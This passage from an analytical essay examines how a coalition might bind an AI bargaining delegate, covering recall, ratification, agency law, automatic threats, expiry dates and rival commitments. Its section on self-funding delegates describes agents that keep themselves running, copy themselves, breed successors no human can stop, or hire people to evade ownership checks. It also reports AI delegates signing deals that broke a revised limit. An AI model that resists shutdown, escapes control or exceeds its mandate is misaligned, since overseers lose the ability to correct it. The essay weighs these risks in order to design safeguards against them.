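If the rival made the low offer instead, the delegate would ask for easier terms, such as paying 1 for accepting. The delegate would then break even instead of losing 0.5, and the coalition would receive 1 instead of 0.5. But a delegate that had received the high offer would also like to pay 1, and would keep the other 1 at the coalition's expense. The coalition cannot tell which offer the delegate received. If it assumes that the rival made the high offer, as it expected, it will reject any payment below 2. A delegate with the low offer would not pay more than 1.5, because beyond that it would lose less by refusing the offer.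 The original contract therefore stands, and the rival has no reason to make the low offer.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) extends the result to a game with many possible offers and shows that such contracts can support any of those offers as the outcome.

Ignorance of the rival's move does not protect every commitment. Suppose the rival picks one of two ports for a joint processing plant, and the coalition's delegate then picks a port too. If they choose the same one, the side that prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The coalition wants its delegate to choose the coalition's port whatever the rival does, so its contract charges the delegate 2 for choosing that port and at least 3 for choosing the other. If the rival has chosen its own port, the delegate loses 2 by following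 the contract. It can instead offer the coalition a flat 2.5 and match the rival's port to earn 1, which reduces its loss to 1.5. The coalition gains 0.5 by accepting, whichever port the rival chose, so it doesn't need to know the rival's choice, and the commitment fails. In the bargaining game, by contrast, any contract change that would get a low offer accepted would cost the coalition money if the offer was high.

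The coalition may also find it hard to stay ignorant. Gerratana and Koçkesen's result requires that nobody can prove what the rival offered, even after the talks. An AI delegate may keep a record of every message, and overseers who can read that record will know when a low offer has arrived. The rival would want them to know, and could publish the offer itself.

### What delay and private information preserve

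Renegotiation usually takes time, and Bester and Sákovics show that this delay preserves part of the advantage of delegation. In their model, the seller's intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate its own contract, but the delay keeps this from removing the whole commitment. If the players are patient enough, there is always some gain from delegating. The table of demands shows a similar effect. A rival that was certain of a recall would refuse to pay 0.60 if it lost nothing by waiting. But if waiting reduces the value by a fifth, the rival's half is worth only 0.40 by the time it gets it, the same amount it would keep by paying the delegate now.

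They also find that delegation brings smaller gains in markets where searching for another trading partner is easier. A car buyer who dislikes a salesman's terms can visit another dealer. The coalition's rival cannot easily find a different zone, so delegation is more useful to the coalition than to the salesman.

Private information can have the same effect as delay. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. They cannot commit to keeping the contract unchanged once the competitor has entered. If both sides have the same information, they will remove any term that has become wasteful, so the contract doesn't deter anyone. If one side has private information, some of the contract's effect can survive, and the firm may produce more after entry than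 would otherwise make sense, which gives a competitor that expects this less reason to enter. Private information usually makes contracts worse, but here it can benefit both the firm and its workers.

Heavy debt can similarly commit a firm to competing more aggressively, which can make its competitors hold back. Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, find that renegotiation with the lender may undermine this commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally does not when they have different information.

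All of these models concern renegotiation, which needs the delegate's consent. An AI delegate could have no reason to consent. In the small bargaining game, the coalition and its delegate escape the contract by sharing the money they save, but a delegate that values only metal has no use for money. Gerratana and Koçkesen mention work by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo on this kind of case, in which the principal and delegate cannot transfer benefits to each other. In some games, contracts between such parties still work as commitments even though the parties can renegotiate them. The coalition can recall its delegate without the delegate's consent, so for a given delay and the same information, recall weakens a commitment at least as much as renegotiation does.

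### Delegates under human correction

If human overseers can always stop or re-instruct an AI delegate, its threats are only as firm as the overseers' resolve. A rival that expects the overseers to give way can ignore a threat to refuse a deal, however convincingly the delegate's instructions are signed and certified.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, provide some evidence that people find a threat more believable when a human has less control over it. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. One group read that President Putin would make the final decision, and the other read that a computer would make it and launch automatically. The second group rated Russia 12.3 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat. In the second group, 20 percent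 strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent in the first.

In their two later studies, one of about 1,060 members of the public and one of 117 members of Parliament, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the statement about who would make the final decision. They reasoned that a real system might well include a human override and that the original wording made it easier to find a difference. They describe the combined evidence from all three studies as somewhat inconsistent. The respondents also judged a threat of nuclear war, not a demand in a negotiation. Schwartz and Horowitz say that even the Soviet retaliation system from the Cold War was only partly automatic, because it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

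When human overseers can recall a delegate, a rival will do better to influence them than to bargain with the delegate. It can set deadlines, warn of what will happen if the talks fail, or offer a benefit to a wavering member. If the overseers are still deciding what they value, it can also try to sway their deliberation. Suppose the rival funds research suggesting that seabed life recovers quickly, and releases it a week before the talks end. If this changes the overseers' minds, they will recall the delegate, and the rival will get the same concession as if they had given in to pressure.

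A principal that knows what it wants can tell its overseers to ignore arguments for recalling its delegate until the talks are over. If the principal is still undecided, ignoring those arguments means suspending the deliberation that the power to recall was meant to serve.

The power of recall weakens the coalition's bargaining position, but this does not show that the coalition should give up recall, since a delegate that nobody can correct has its own dangers. The coalition may be able to reduce this weakness by limiting when, how quickly, and for what reasons it can recall the delegate.

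The power to recall a delegate weakens it only if the rival expects better terms from whoever takes over. In an extreme form of this problem, which economists call the Coase conjecture, a seller who can quickly cut its price after each refusal has to start near its lowest price because buyers know they can wait. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) studies a principal that bargains with an opponent and can hand the talks to a biased agent, who knows privately how costly an agreement would be. The Coase conjecture fails in this model as long as the principal is less eager to agree than the agent when the costs are highest. If the coalition would be harder to satisfy than its delegate, the rival has little reason to hope for a recall.

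### Slow, outside and limited recall

The simplest compromise is to make recall slow. The coalition could require six months' notice, or let its members change the mandate only at an annual meeting. Values usually change slowly, so this would not cost the coalition much, while a rival that wanted to wait for a recall would have to wait longer. How much the delay helps depends on what it costs the rival. If the coalition would settle for half after a recall, and waiting costs the rival a fraction c of what it then gets, the rival will pay up to

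1 − 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.5c

to reach a deal at once. If c is 0.1, the delegate can hold out for 0.55, and if c is 0.5, for 0.75. If the rival can mine on its own during the notice period, waiting may cost it nothing, and slow recall then gives no protection.

The coalition could also give the power of recall to a third party, such as a court or a trustee. As with the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, this works only if the third party has nothing to gain from a release. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties*, show that adding a third party can solve some contracting problems that two parties cannot solve alone. One reason is that a fine paid by one person to another destroys nothing, so the parties cannot avoid any waste by renegotiating it.

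The bargaining game suggests another precaution, keeping the trustee from learning what the rival has offered. The coalition could then ask for a recall only by explaining how its values had changed. A trustee that also knew the talks were about to collapse would face the same pressure as the coalition. The rival could try to defeat this secrecy by publishing its offers.

Ideally, the coalition could recall its delegate when its values changed but not when it came under pressure. But a coalition that wants to give way can say that its values have changed, and may come to believe it. One possible test is to charge for recall, for example by making the coalition forfeit money to a charity. In Dutta's model, commitment is possible only because conceding has a cost. However, a single charge may not distinguish a coalition whose values have changed from one that is giving in to pressure.

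Suppose the delegate demands 0.60, the rival offers 0.50 and the talks are about to fail. The coalition would gain 0.50 by giving way, so the forfeit must be at least that large to stop it. Now suppose the delegate has a floor of only 0.35, and the coalition concludes, before the delegate signs anything, that leaving the seabed alone is worth 0.55. Stopping a deal at 0.35 would gain the coalition only 0.20, so a forfeit large enough to keep it from giving way in the first case would also keep it from correcting the delegate in the second.

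The coalition could avoid this by letting its members raise a floor at any time, free of charge, but lower one only after a long delay. The rival would then gain little by persuading them that the ecosystem mattered less. This rule protects the coalition from selling something it later learns to value, but it doesn't help a coalition that concludes that only the metal mattered and wants its delegate to stop defending the ecosystem. The coalition might partly solve this by letting members exchange one protection for another, such as a lower floor on the ecosystem for a higher one on metal, as long as the floors together became no easier for the rival to meet. Members would first have to agree on how to compare the two goods.

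Delaying the effect of members' conclusions would be easier to administer. The coalition could let its members reach any conclusion, but apply it only to negotiations that had not yet begun. The rival's arguments during the talks could then influence later bargains but not the current one. This suits a coalition that expects to bargain many times, but helps little if it expects to divide the zone only once.

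### Deals that need approval at home

Instead of keeping the power to recall its delegate, the coalition could let the delegate negotiate freely and require members to approve the result. Governments make many treaties this way. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described the process as a game on two levels. Negotiators try to reach an agreement with each other at one level, and at the other each needs the support of people at home, such as legislators, interest groups or voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home the negotiator's win-set.

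An agreement must lie in both sides' win-sets. A larger win-set therefore makes agreement more likely, but also makes it easier for the other side to push the negotiator towards a worse deal. A negotiator with a small win-set can say that she would like to accept a proposal but could never get it approved at home. The idea comes from Schelling, who gave the example of an American executive that got better terms when Congress had fixed its position. Putnam concluded that a government more independent of domestic pressure may be weaker in international negotiations.

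Suppose some members would approve any deal that gave the coalition at least 0.30, while those who care most about the ecosystem insist on 0.60. If both groups must agree, the rival has to offer 0.60 to get a deal. The rival only needs to believe that the second group would reject a lower offer, so the coalition doesn't have to invent a floor or prove that a delegate will keep to it.

An undecided coalition can gain from this arrangement even if its members would probably have accepted less. Suppose they will decide together, after more deliberation, and the rival must make its offer before they finish. With probability p, they will conclude that they need 0.60, and otherwise 0.30 will be enough. An offer of 0.60 leaves the rival 0.40 for certain. An offer of 0.30 leaves it 0.70 if the members approve and nothing if they don't, which is worth 0.70(1 − p) on average. The rival should make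 the higher offer if

0.70(1 − p) < 0.40,

which means p must exceed about 43 percent. At 45 percent, the members would probably have settled for 0.30, but the rival still offers them 0.60 because it cannot afford the risk of a refusal. Here the coalition's indecision helps it. If the rival had known in advance that the members would accept 0.30, it would have offered no more.

The advantage shrinks if the rival can do well without a deal. If it can get 0.30 by mining on its own, the low offer is worth 0.70(1 − p) + 0.30p to it, and it makes the high offer only if p is above 75 percent. Below that, it makes the low offer, and the talks fail whenever the members turn out to need more.

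The members must also be unable to bargain further themselves. If they can reject a deal and then ask the rival for slightly better terms, the rival will treat the first agreement as an opening bid. Limiting members to accepting or rejecting the whole deal avoids this, and the United States Congress has handled many trade agreements this way. Even then, members will approve any deal they prefer to no deal, so requiring their approval protects only their real minimum. Unlike a fixed floor, it does not let the delegate hold out for 0.60 when everyone in the coalition would be glad of 0.40.

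Evidence that a demanding constituency helps a negotiator is mixed. Simon Hug and Thomas König's 2002 article *In View of Ratification* found that European governments facing harder ratification at home did better at keeping unwelcome issues out of the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. But the seabed coalition needs to win a larger share of something both sides want, which is harder than excluding an issue.

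The case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, which Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson in 1993, give this idea less support. Leaders seldom stirred up opposition at home to limit what they could concede, and rarely gained much when they did. They may prefer to keep their freedom, and foreign governments can often judge for themselves how strong the opposition is. Formal work by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff in 1997 suggests that a moderately hostile legislature can improve a negotiator's terms, but that a very hostile one may leave no deal both countries would accept.

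Approval can also fail after the negotiators have signed. Putnam called this involuntary defection, because the negotiator wants to keep the agreement but cannot get it approved. President Woodrow Wilson helped write the Treaty of Versailles, and the Senate then refused to ratify it. A rival that fears such a refusal may demand compensation for the risk, or try to win over the voters who will decide. For example, it could offer one coalition member a share of the revenue, which would cost much less than improving the deal for everyone.

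An approval requirement works only if the other side believes the members might refuse. The other side may doubt this if an AI delegate writes the summary the members vote on. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system that chooses which options to present, and how to describe the trade-offs between them, can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign. If the members approve whatever the delegate brings them, the other side can disregard them and bargain with the delegate alone. An undecided group may depend especially on how someone else frames the choice.

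### What the law lets a principal undo

A coalition cannot make a firm commitment just by promising in a contract never to recall its delegate. American agency law, as the American Law Institute summarized it in the 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, generally lets a principal end a delegate's authority at any time by notifying the delegate, even if the principal has agreed not to. The delegate may be able to claim damages, but its authority still ends.

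As an exception, a power can be irrevocable if it protects an interest of the person who holds it. For example, a lender may hold an irrevocable power to sell a borrower's property if the borrower doesn't repay. An AI system has no legal interest of its own to protect, so a coalition that wanted to use this exception would have to give the power to a person or an organization.

The law does little to prevent renegotiation either. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not usually interfere when both parties to a contract agree to cancel it and sign a new one. A clause that forbids later changes is a weak safeguard, since the same parties can agree to remove it. The coalition has to rely instead on delay, ignorance or an outsider whose consent is hard to get.

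A principal can still be bound by what a delegate does after its authority is withdrawn. If the principal's words or conduct have led the other side to reasonably believe that the delegate may act for it, the delegate has what lawyers call apparent authority. This can outlast the real authority until the other side has reason to know that the real authority has ended. A coalition that recalls its delegate should therefore tell the rival at once, although the notice will reveal that the coalition is having second thoughts.

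The delegate may fail to act on the new instructions anyway. In some of Liu's simulated negotiations, the person tightened the limit after talks began. Of the agreements that AI models reached after the change, 13 percent satisfied only the old limit. A counterparty that had seen the old mandate and heard nothing about the new one might have a good argument for enforcing such a deal.

Current rules on automated contracts mostly make it harder for the user of a system to escape its agreements. Under Ohio's version of a uniform American statute, reproduced by Trellis, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on the subject in July 2024. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers the use of AI and transactions between machines. The model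 law has no force in a country until that country adopts it into its own law.

It may be hard to trace an AI system's actions to the will of any particular party, as an UNCITRAL working paper notes. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) addresses this problem. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under a separate article, however, the other party generally may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

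These rules do not help a principal that changes its mind about its values, because a deal that gives up the ecosystem is not unexpected if the mandate told the delegate to bargain for metal. But the freedom to agree on a procedure could be useful. Two companies could agree, for example, that an AI system's signature binds its user only after a trustee has confirmed it, or that a recall takes effect 60 days after notice. They would have to write such terms themselves. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

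A coalition of governments would probably make its seabed agreement by treaty, so different rules would apply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot escape a treaty because its representative exceeded a limit on their authority to consent, unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit beforehand. If the coalition kept its floor private and its delegate signed for less, the floor would therefore give it no legal protection.

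## What can go wrong when the delegate cannot be recalled

If nobody can recall the coalition's delegate, the rival gains nothing by waiting for the coalition to overrule it. But the coalition also loses its usual way of handling situations the mandate didn't foresee. No written objective covers every situation, so a principal normally watches its agent and corrects it, whereas this delegate has only the mandate to go on. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) argues that current proposals for governing AI agents all assume a principal who is still there to make such corrections.

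### Mistakes in the mandate

The coalition may write the mandate badly. Suppose it wants 60 percent of the nodules but tells its delegate to insist on 60 percent of the zone's area. The rival can meet that demand by handing over the barren parts, and the delegate will sign.

The dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, arose from a rule with a similar flaw. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where some customers traded with borrowed funds. If its software calculated that a borrower might be unable to repay, it closed the borrower's position at the best price available, without asking. The rule was sensible as long as other people were offering reasonable prices. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the best price available was about 250 times the market rate. Two customers' accounts paid 3,092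 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. The seller, B2C2, also traded through software, and its programmer had entered a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would keep running if the market was empty.

A maximum price would have prevented the loss. The coalition can likewise give its delegate limits on the result as well as an objective, for example by forbidding any deal that leaves the coalition with less than half of the known nodules. It can also rehearse the negotiation many times before the real talks start, while it can still change the mandate.

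### Changed facts and changed values

A mandate that is right at first can become wrong later. If manufacturers develop cheap batteries that need none of the metals in the nodules, the delegate will keep conceding protection for the ecosystem to win metal that few people want. The coalition could guard against this by tying the mandate to something measurable, such as the published price of nickel. But it has to think of each condition in advance and choose measurements that the rival cannot influence. Leskelä notes that automatic commitments lack flexibility when something unpredictable happens, and that choosing good triggers is harder for a party that understands its rivals poorly.

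Changed values are harder to provide for, because no published price reflects them. If the coalition's members conclude in the fourth year that nobody should mine the zone, their delegate will still pursue metal as instructed, and so will work against them. A limited power of recall would help, but it would somewhat reduce the coalition's leverage. The delegate could also obtain a right for the coalition to buy back, at a price fixed in the deal, any area that the rival has not yet mined. The rival would charge for this right, but it would have no reason to hold out for more if the coalition changed its mind, because the deal would already set the buy-back price.

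The coalition's members may also fail to notice that they have been defending the wrong thing. Suppose the delegate wins most of the metal, and for ten years the revenue pays for members' schools and pensions. Mining ministries grow, while the people who spoke for the ecosystem have less to protect. If the members then conclude that metal was what mattered all along, they may be unable to tell whether they reasoned their way to that view or got used to the money. Unlike the other failures, this one would look like success. The coalition could reduce the danger by locking the revenue in a trust until the deliberation is over, or by leaving the deliberation to people who receive none of the revenue. Members could also write down at the outset which arguments would change their minds, and later compare their reasoning with the list.

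### Delegates that pay for themselves

The coalition could stop most delegates by refusing to pay for the computers they run on. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that today's AI agents typically depend on computing resources that a human operator provides, but treats agents that can sustain and extend their own operation as a near-term possibility. A delegate that controlled the revenue from a mined area could be such an agent. Almost any objective would give it a reason to keep running, because it cannot win more metal after it shuts down. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this tendency and cites work in which existing models made live copies of themselves on the same machine. If the delegate built a successor with the same mandate, an expiry date that applied only to the original would achieve little.

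A successor to the delegate might not keep the mandate. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, issue tokens to pay for their computing and breed new agents. Hu and Fangting report that the descendants' behaviour diverged. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites the same project as a working example of agents that no human can stop.

Making a human legally responsible for every agent may not be enough. Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a human heir. They then imagined alternating attacks on the standard and repairs to it. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it and so becomes its own heir, while its paperwork still meets the standard. The scenario is fiction, but it illustrates how a human can own a delegate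 on paper without controlling it.

A simpler protection is to keep the winnings away from the delegate. The deal can send revenue straight to the coalition or a trustee, and the mandate can forbid the delegate to buy computing power or create other agents. Outside companies can also help. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) point out that even where nobody can freeze an account or halt a transaction, authorities can often act at the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, though there are ways around these controls.

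### Threats that nobody meant to carry out

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a principal may be tempted to give its delegate a very large one. Suppose the coalition's delegate has orders to close members' ports to the rival's ships for ten years if the rival mines without an agreement. The coalition never expects this to happen, but the delegate may close the ports anyway if a sensor gives a false reading, or if the rival misunderstood the threat or committed itself to mining before hearing about it.

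Nuclear planners faced this problem with far more at stake. In a 1979 memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019), William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, opposed plans to launch American missiles as soon as electronic systems warned of an attack. He thought the systems were not good enough to establish that an attack was under way. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled incoming American missiles. According to Hunt's *The Dead Hand*, a review of David Hoffman's history of the arms race, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had ten minutes to decide what to do. He disregarded standing protocol and correctly reported a false alarm.

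The best-known example of an automatic threat, the Soviet retaliation system called Perimeter or Dead Hand, still depended on people. It stayed semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis, and it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. According to David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, planners first drew up a fully automatic system but had second thoughts. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), which quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, adds that once switched on, the system had to check four conditions, including whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.

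A delegate should check more than one condition before it acts, because most alarms from a single system can be false even when the system is fairly accurate. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that the rival secretly mines. The coalition's sensors detect secret mining 95 percent of the time, but they have a 3 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a year without it. Each year, then, there is a 1.9 percent chance of a true alarm and about a 2.9 percent chance of a false one, so about six alarms in ten are false. If the delegate acts only when two independent systems with these error rates agree, about one alarm in twenty is false, and the delegate still catches 90 percent of real violations. This improvement depends on the systems failing for different reasons. Leskelä mentions that weather anomalies have contributed to mistaken near-launches, and a storm could easily affect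 two sensors at once.

A secret threat deters no one but carries the same risk of accident as a public one. Even the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator said he was never told about Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

The coalition could also make the threat smaller. Forethought suggests that AI systems could answer a minor violation with a minor response, which the Soviet system could not do. A delegate that closed the ports for a week, and for longer only if the mining continued, would give both sides time to discover a mistake.

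### Stopping a delegate and undoing its deals

Most of these remedies limit what the delegate does next but don't undo the deals it has already signed. A delegate that loses its authority after six years may have given the rival fifty-year mining rights in its first week. Conversely, a delegate that nobody can stop may do little harm if the coalition can reverse each of its deals.

Smart contracts show that the results of a program can sometimes be reversed even when the program itself cannot be changed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many independent computers. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, and in most cases nobody, including the person who wrote it, can change it after its release. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum network. In 2016 an attacker found that its code would let someone withdraw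 money repeatedly before it updated their balance, and drained about $60 million worth of ether, according to Fortune (2026). The code ran as written, and the fund's users could not edit it. But on 20 July 2016 the Ethereum community reversed the result by changing the rules of the whole network, which is called a hard fork. Hu and Fangting note that the fork was contested.

The opposite happened in November 2017 to users of digital wallets made by a company called Parity. The wallets all relied on one shared piece of code. A user took ownership of it, apparently without realizing what it was, and destroyed it. This stopped the program and trapped the money, blocking 587 wallets that held about 513,774 ether, according to Parity's own account, quoted by Sophos. The law firm Proskauer says that somebody had pointed out the flaw in August and that Parity had not fixed it. Fortune (2019) reported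 that the company's developers argued for another hard fork and did not get one. In the online discussion of *EIP-999*, a proposal to restore the destroyed code, one participant compared such proposals to court cases because they set precedents.

The Quoine case adds a legal obstacle. Quoine was technically able to undo the 13 trades and did so the next day. But its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and the court held by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. According to the law firm WongPartnership, the court recognized a narrow exception. A party may get out of a contract if whoever programmed the other side's software knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept its offer, and meant to take advantage of that. A coalition whose delegate had made an ordinary bad bargain could not use this exception.

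AI developers have paid little attention to reversing what agents do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes rollbacks, tools that would void or undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. No software can restore an ecosystem that the rival has already mined.

The coalition therefore needs separate rules for the delegate and for its deals. It could allow itself and the rival to amend a signed deal if both agree. It would lose little leverage by doing so, because the rival has already accepted the terms and the coalition can refuse worse ones. The coalition cannot apply the same rule to the delegate's floor, because the rival would always agree to lower it. The coalition could also limit how long any deal the delegate signs can last, and prohibit mining in the most fragile areas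 until the members have finished deliberating.

### Choosing an expiry date

The most obvious safeguard is a date on which both the mandate and the deals made under it lapse. Suppose the mandate gains the coalition 0.2 a year while it fits the coalition's values and costs it 0.5 a year afterwards. The chance that it stops fitting is 5 percent a year, which for simplicity acts continuously, and once it stops it never fits again. The probability that it still fits after t years is e^(−0.05t), so the expected gain per year at that point is

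0.2e^(−0.05t) − 0.5(1 − e^(−0.05t)) = 0.7e^(−0.05t) − 0.5.

This falls to zero when e^(0.05t) = 1.4, and the best expiry date is therefore

t = ln(1.4)/0.05 ≈ 6.7 years.

At that point the mandate still has a 71 percent chance of fitting. The coalition should let it lapse anyway, because the harm if it doesn't fit is greater than the benefit if it does.

The total expected gain from a mandate that lasts T years is

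14(1 − e^(−0.05T)) − 0.5T.

The coalition's average gain is 0.64 for a mandate of 6.7 years and turns negative for mandates longer than about 14 years. With a 30-year mandate, the coalition would lose about 4.1 on average. The 6.7-year and 14-year figures are both inversely proportional to the yearly chance of a misfit.

| Yearly chance that the mandate stops fitting | Best expiry date | Expected gain by then | Total turns negative | Most the delegate can demand at the start |
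|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.6 years | 3.18 | 71.5 years | 0.91 |
| 5% | 6.7 years | 0.64 | 14.3 years | 0.65 |
| 20% | 1.7 years | 0.16 | 3.6 years | 0.54 |

The last column comes from a separate calculation of how an expiry date gives the rival a reason to wait. It assumes that the coalition will settle for half of the zone once the mandate lapses, and that each year of waiting reduces the zone's value to the rival by 5 percent. With T years left, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.95^T to the rival, and the delegate can demand only the remainder. A delegate with 6.7 years left can hold out for 0.65 of the zone, but if the talks drag on until one year is left, it can get no more than about 0.53. A coalition that expects to change its mind soon needs a short mandate, which gives its delegate little leverage.

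The coalition could hide the mandate's end date by drawing it at random, so that the mandate is equally likely to lapse at any moment. The rival would then never know that the end was near, and the delegate could keep insisting on about 0.58 until the mandate lapsed. But under the best scheme of this kind, the mandate lasts 3.7 years on average and the expected gain is only 0.34, because some mandates end too early and others too late.

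Periodic renewal raises the coalition's expected gain more. If the coalition checks the mandate every 6.7 years and renews it only if it still fits, the expected total rises from 0.64 to 2.2. Checking every two years raises it to 3.5. But the coalition can give in on each renewal date, and the rival can wait until then to apply pressure.

Forethought raises two further objections to fixed terms. The party that has grown stronger by the expiry date will get better terms in the next deal, so a short agreement protects the weaker party less than a long one. Both parties may also start racing for a strong position as the date approaches, and the original deal could collapse before it expires. But Forethought also gives an example in which the chance to reconsider helped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how much the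 continent's resources would be worth to them. Without that provision, they might not have signed.

The calculation also shows how much recall is worth. A coalition that could stop its delegate and undo its deals as soon as the mandate stopped fitting would expect 0.2 a year for an average of 20 years, or 4 in total. Even if recall weakened the delegate so much that it won only 0.04 a year, the total would be 0.8, more than the 0.64 from the best one-off mandate without recall. Both totals assume that the members notice at once when the mandate no longer fits, but they might not if the delegate's winnings had influenced their deliberation.

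### How AI delegates differ from the precedents

Smart contracts and B2C2's trading program are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. That is why the Singapore court could look to what the programmer knew. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts such programs with AI agents, which interpret language, revise their plans and choose whom to deal with. A capable AI delegate might well have recognized a price 250 times the market rate as an error. It might also recognize that 60 percent of an empty seabed is not what the coalition wanted.

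But letting the delegate interpret its mandate flexibly introduces other errors. Marino and Juels describe an AI agent that was supposed to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A delegate that reads its mandate sensibly is also harder to predict than one that reads it literally, so the rival has less reason to believe that it will hold firm. If the delegate can conclude that its principal would not want the talks to fail, the rival can try to persuade it to concede on those grounds.

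Perimeter was also built for one emergency, in which people might have had only minutes to act. A seabed negotiation may take years, so the coalition would usually have time to notice a failure, even if it could do nothing about it. Its rival would also have an interest in keeping the bad deal, whereas after the attack on The DAO, most of the people whose agreement mattered wanted the money returned.

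### The risks of having no commitment

Every binding agreement carries some of these risks, as defenders of commitment can point out. People take out thirty-year mortgages before they know where they will want to live, and treaties bind governments that nobody has yet elected. But ordinary agreements come with ways out. Courts can release someone who signed under duress or by mistake, though Forethought notes that they do so only in fairly extreme cases. A delegate that cannot be recalled offers no such release unless the coalition designs one in advance.

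Commitment can also make people less hasty. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes two of Thompson's sources, who said the Soviet Union built the system partly to restrain its own leaders. A leader who was sure the country could strike back after an attack had less reason to launch at the first warning. Similarly, coalition members who knew a delegate was protecting their minimum terms might feel less pressure to settle their values before the rival acted.

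Not committing also harms some parties, such as the weaker of Forethought's two great powers if it waits too long to make a deal. In the seabed case, if the rival mines while the coalition debates, the losers might be the ecosystem and poorer states that have no mining ships and never secure a share.

The expiry calculation treated having no delegate as worth zero. Suppose instead that without one, the coalition would lose 0.1 a year to the rival's mining, whatever its values turned out to be. Compared with that, the mandate gains 0.3 a year while it fits and loses 0.4 a year afterwards. At a 5 percent yearly chance of a misfit, the best expiry date moves from 6.7 years to ln(1.75)/0.05, or about 11.2, and the total stays positive for about 25 years instead of 14. Both figures therefore depend heavily on how much the coalition would lose by doing nothing, and a coalition that is frightened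 of its rival may overestimate that loss.

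## When both sides send committed delegates

The coalition's rival can send a committed delegate too. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each may send a delegate that insists on 60. If neither does, they split the units evenly. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other side accepts the remaining 40. If both do, their demands total 120 and each gets nothing.

| One party's payoff | The other sends no delegate | The other sends a delegate |
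|---|---|---|
| It sends no delegate | 50 | 40 |
| It sends a delegate | 60 | 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A party gains 10 by committing against an uncommitted opponent and loses 40 by committing against a committed one. So there are two stable outcomes in which exactly one side commits, and the side that visibly commits first gets the better deal.

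If neither party can see what the other has chosen, there is also an equilibrium in which both randomize. Let q be the probability that the other side commits. A party that commits gets 60(1 − q) on average, and a party that doesn't gets 40q + 50(1 − q). These are equal when q = 0.2, so each side commits 20 percent of the time and gets 48 on average. The talks fail when both commit, which happens 4 percent of the time. Each party would be 2 units better off if neither could commit.

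For any demand D above 50, each side commits with probability (D − 50)/50 and expects D(100 − D)/50.

| Demand | How often each side commits | What each side expects | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10% | 49.5 | 1% |
| 60 | 20% | 48 | 4% |
| 70 | 40% | 42 | 16% |
| 80 | 60% | 32 | 36% |
| 90 | 80% | 18 | 64% |

A larger demand gives more to a side that commits alone and leaves less for the side that gives way, so both sides risk committing more often.

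The figures assume that each side correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about this promise would have reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

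### When hard bargaining cancels out

Delegates that value failure at their floor, and bargain for more, do not clash as easily. If the coalition's floor is r and the rival's is s, and the two add up to no more than a dollar, the Nash solution gives the coalition

(1 + r − s)/2.

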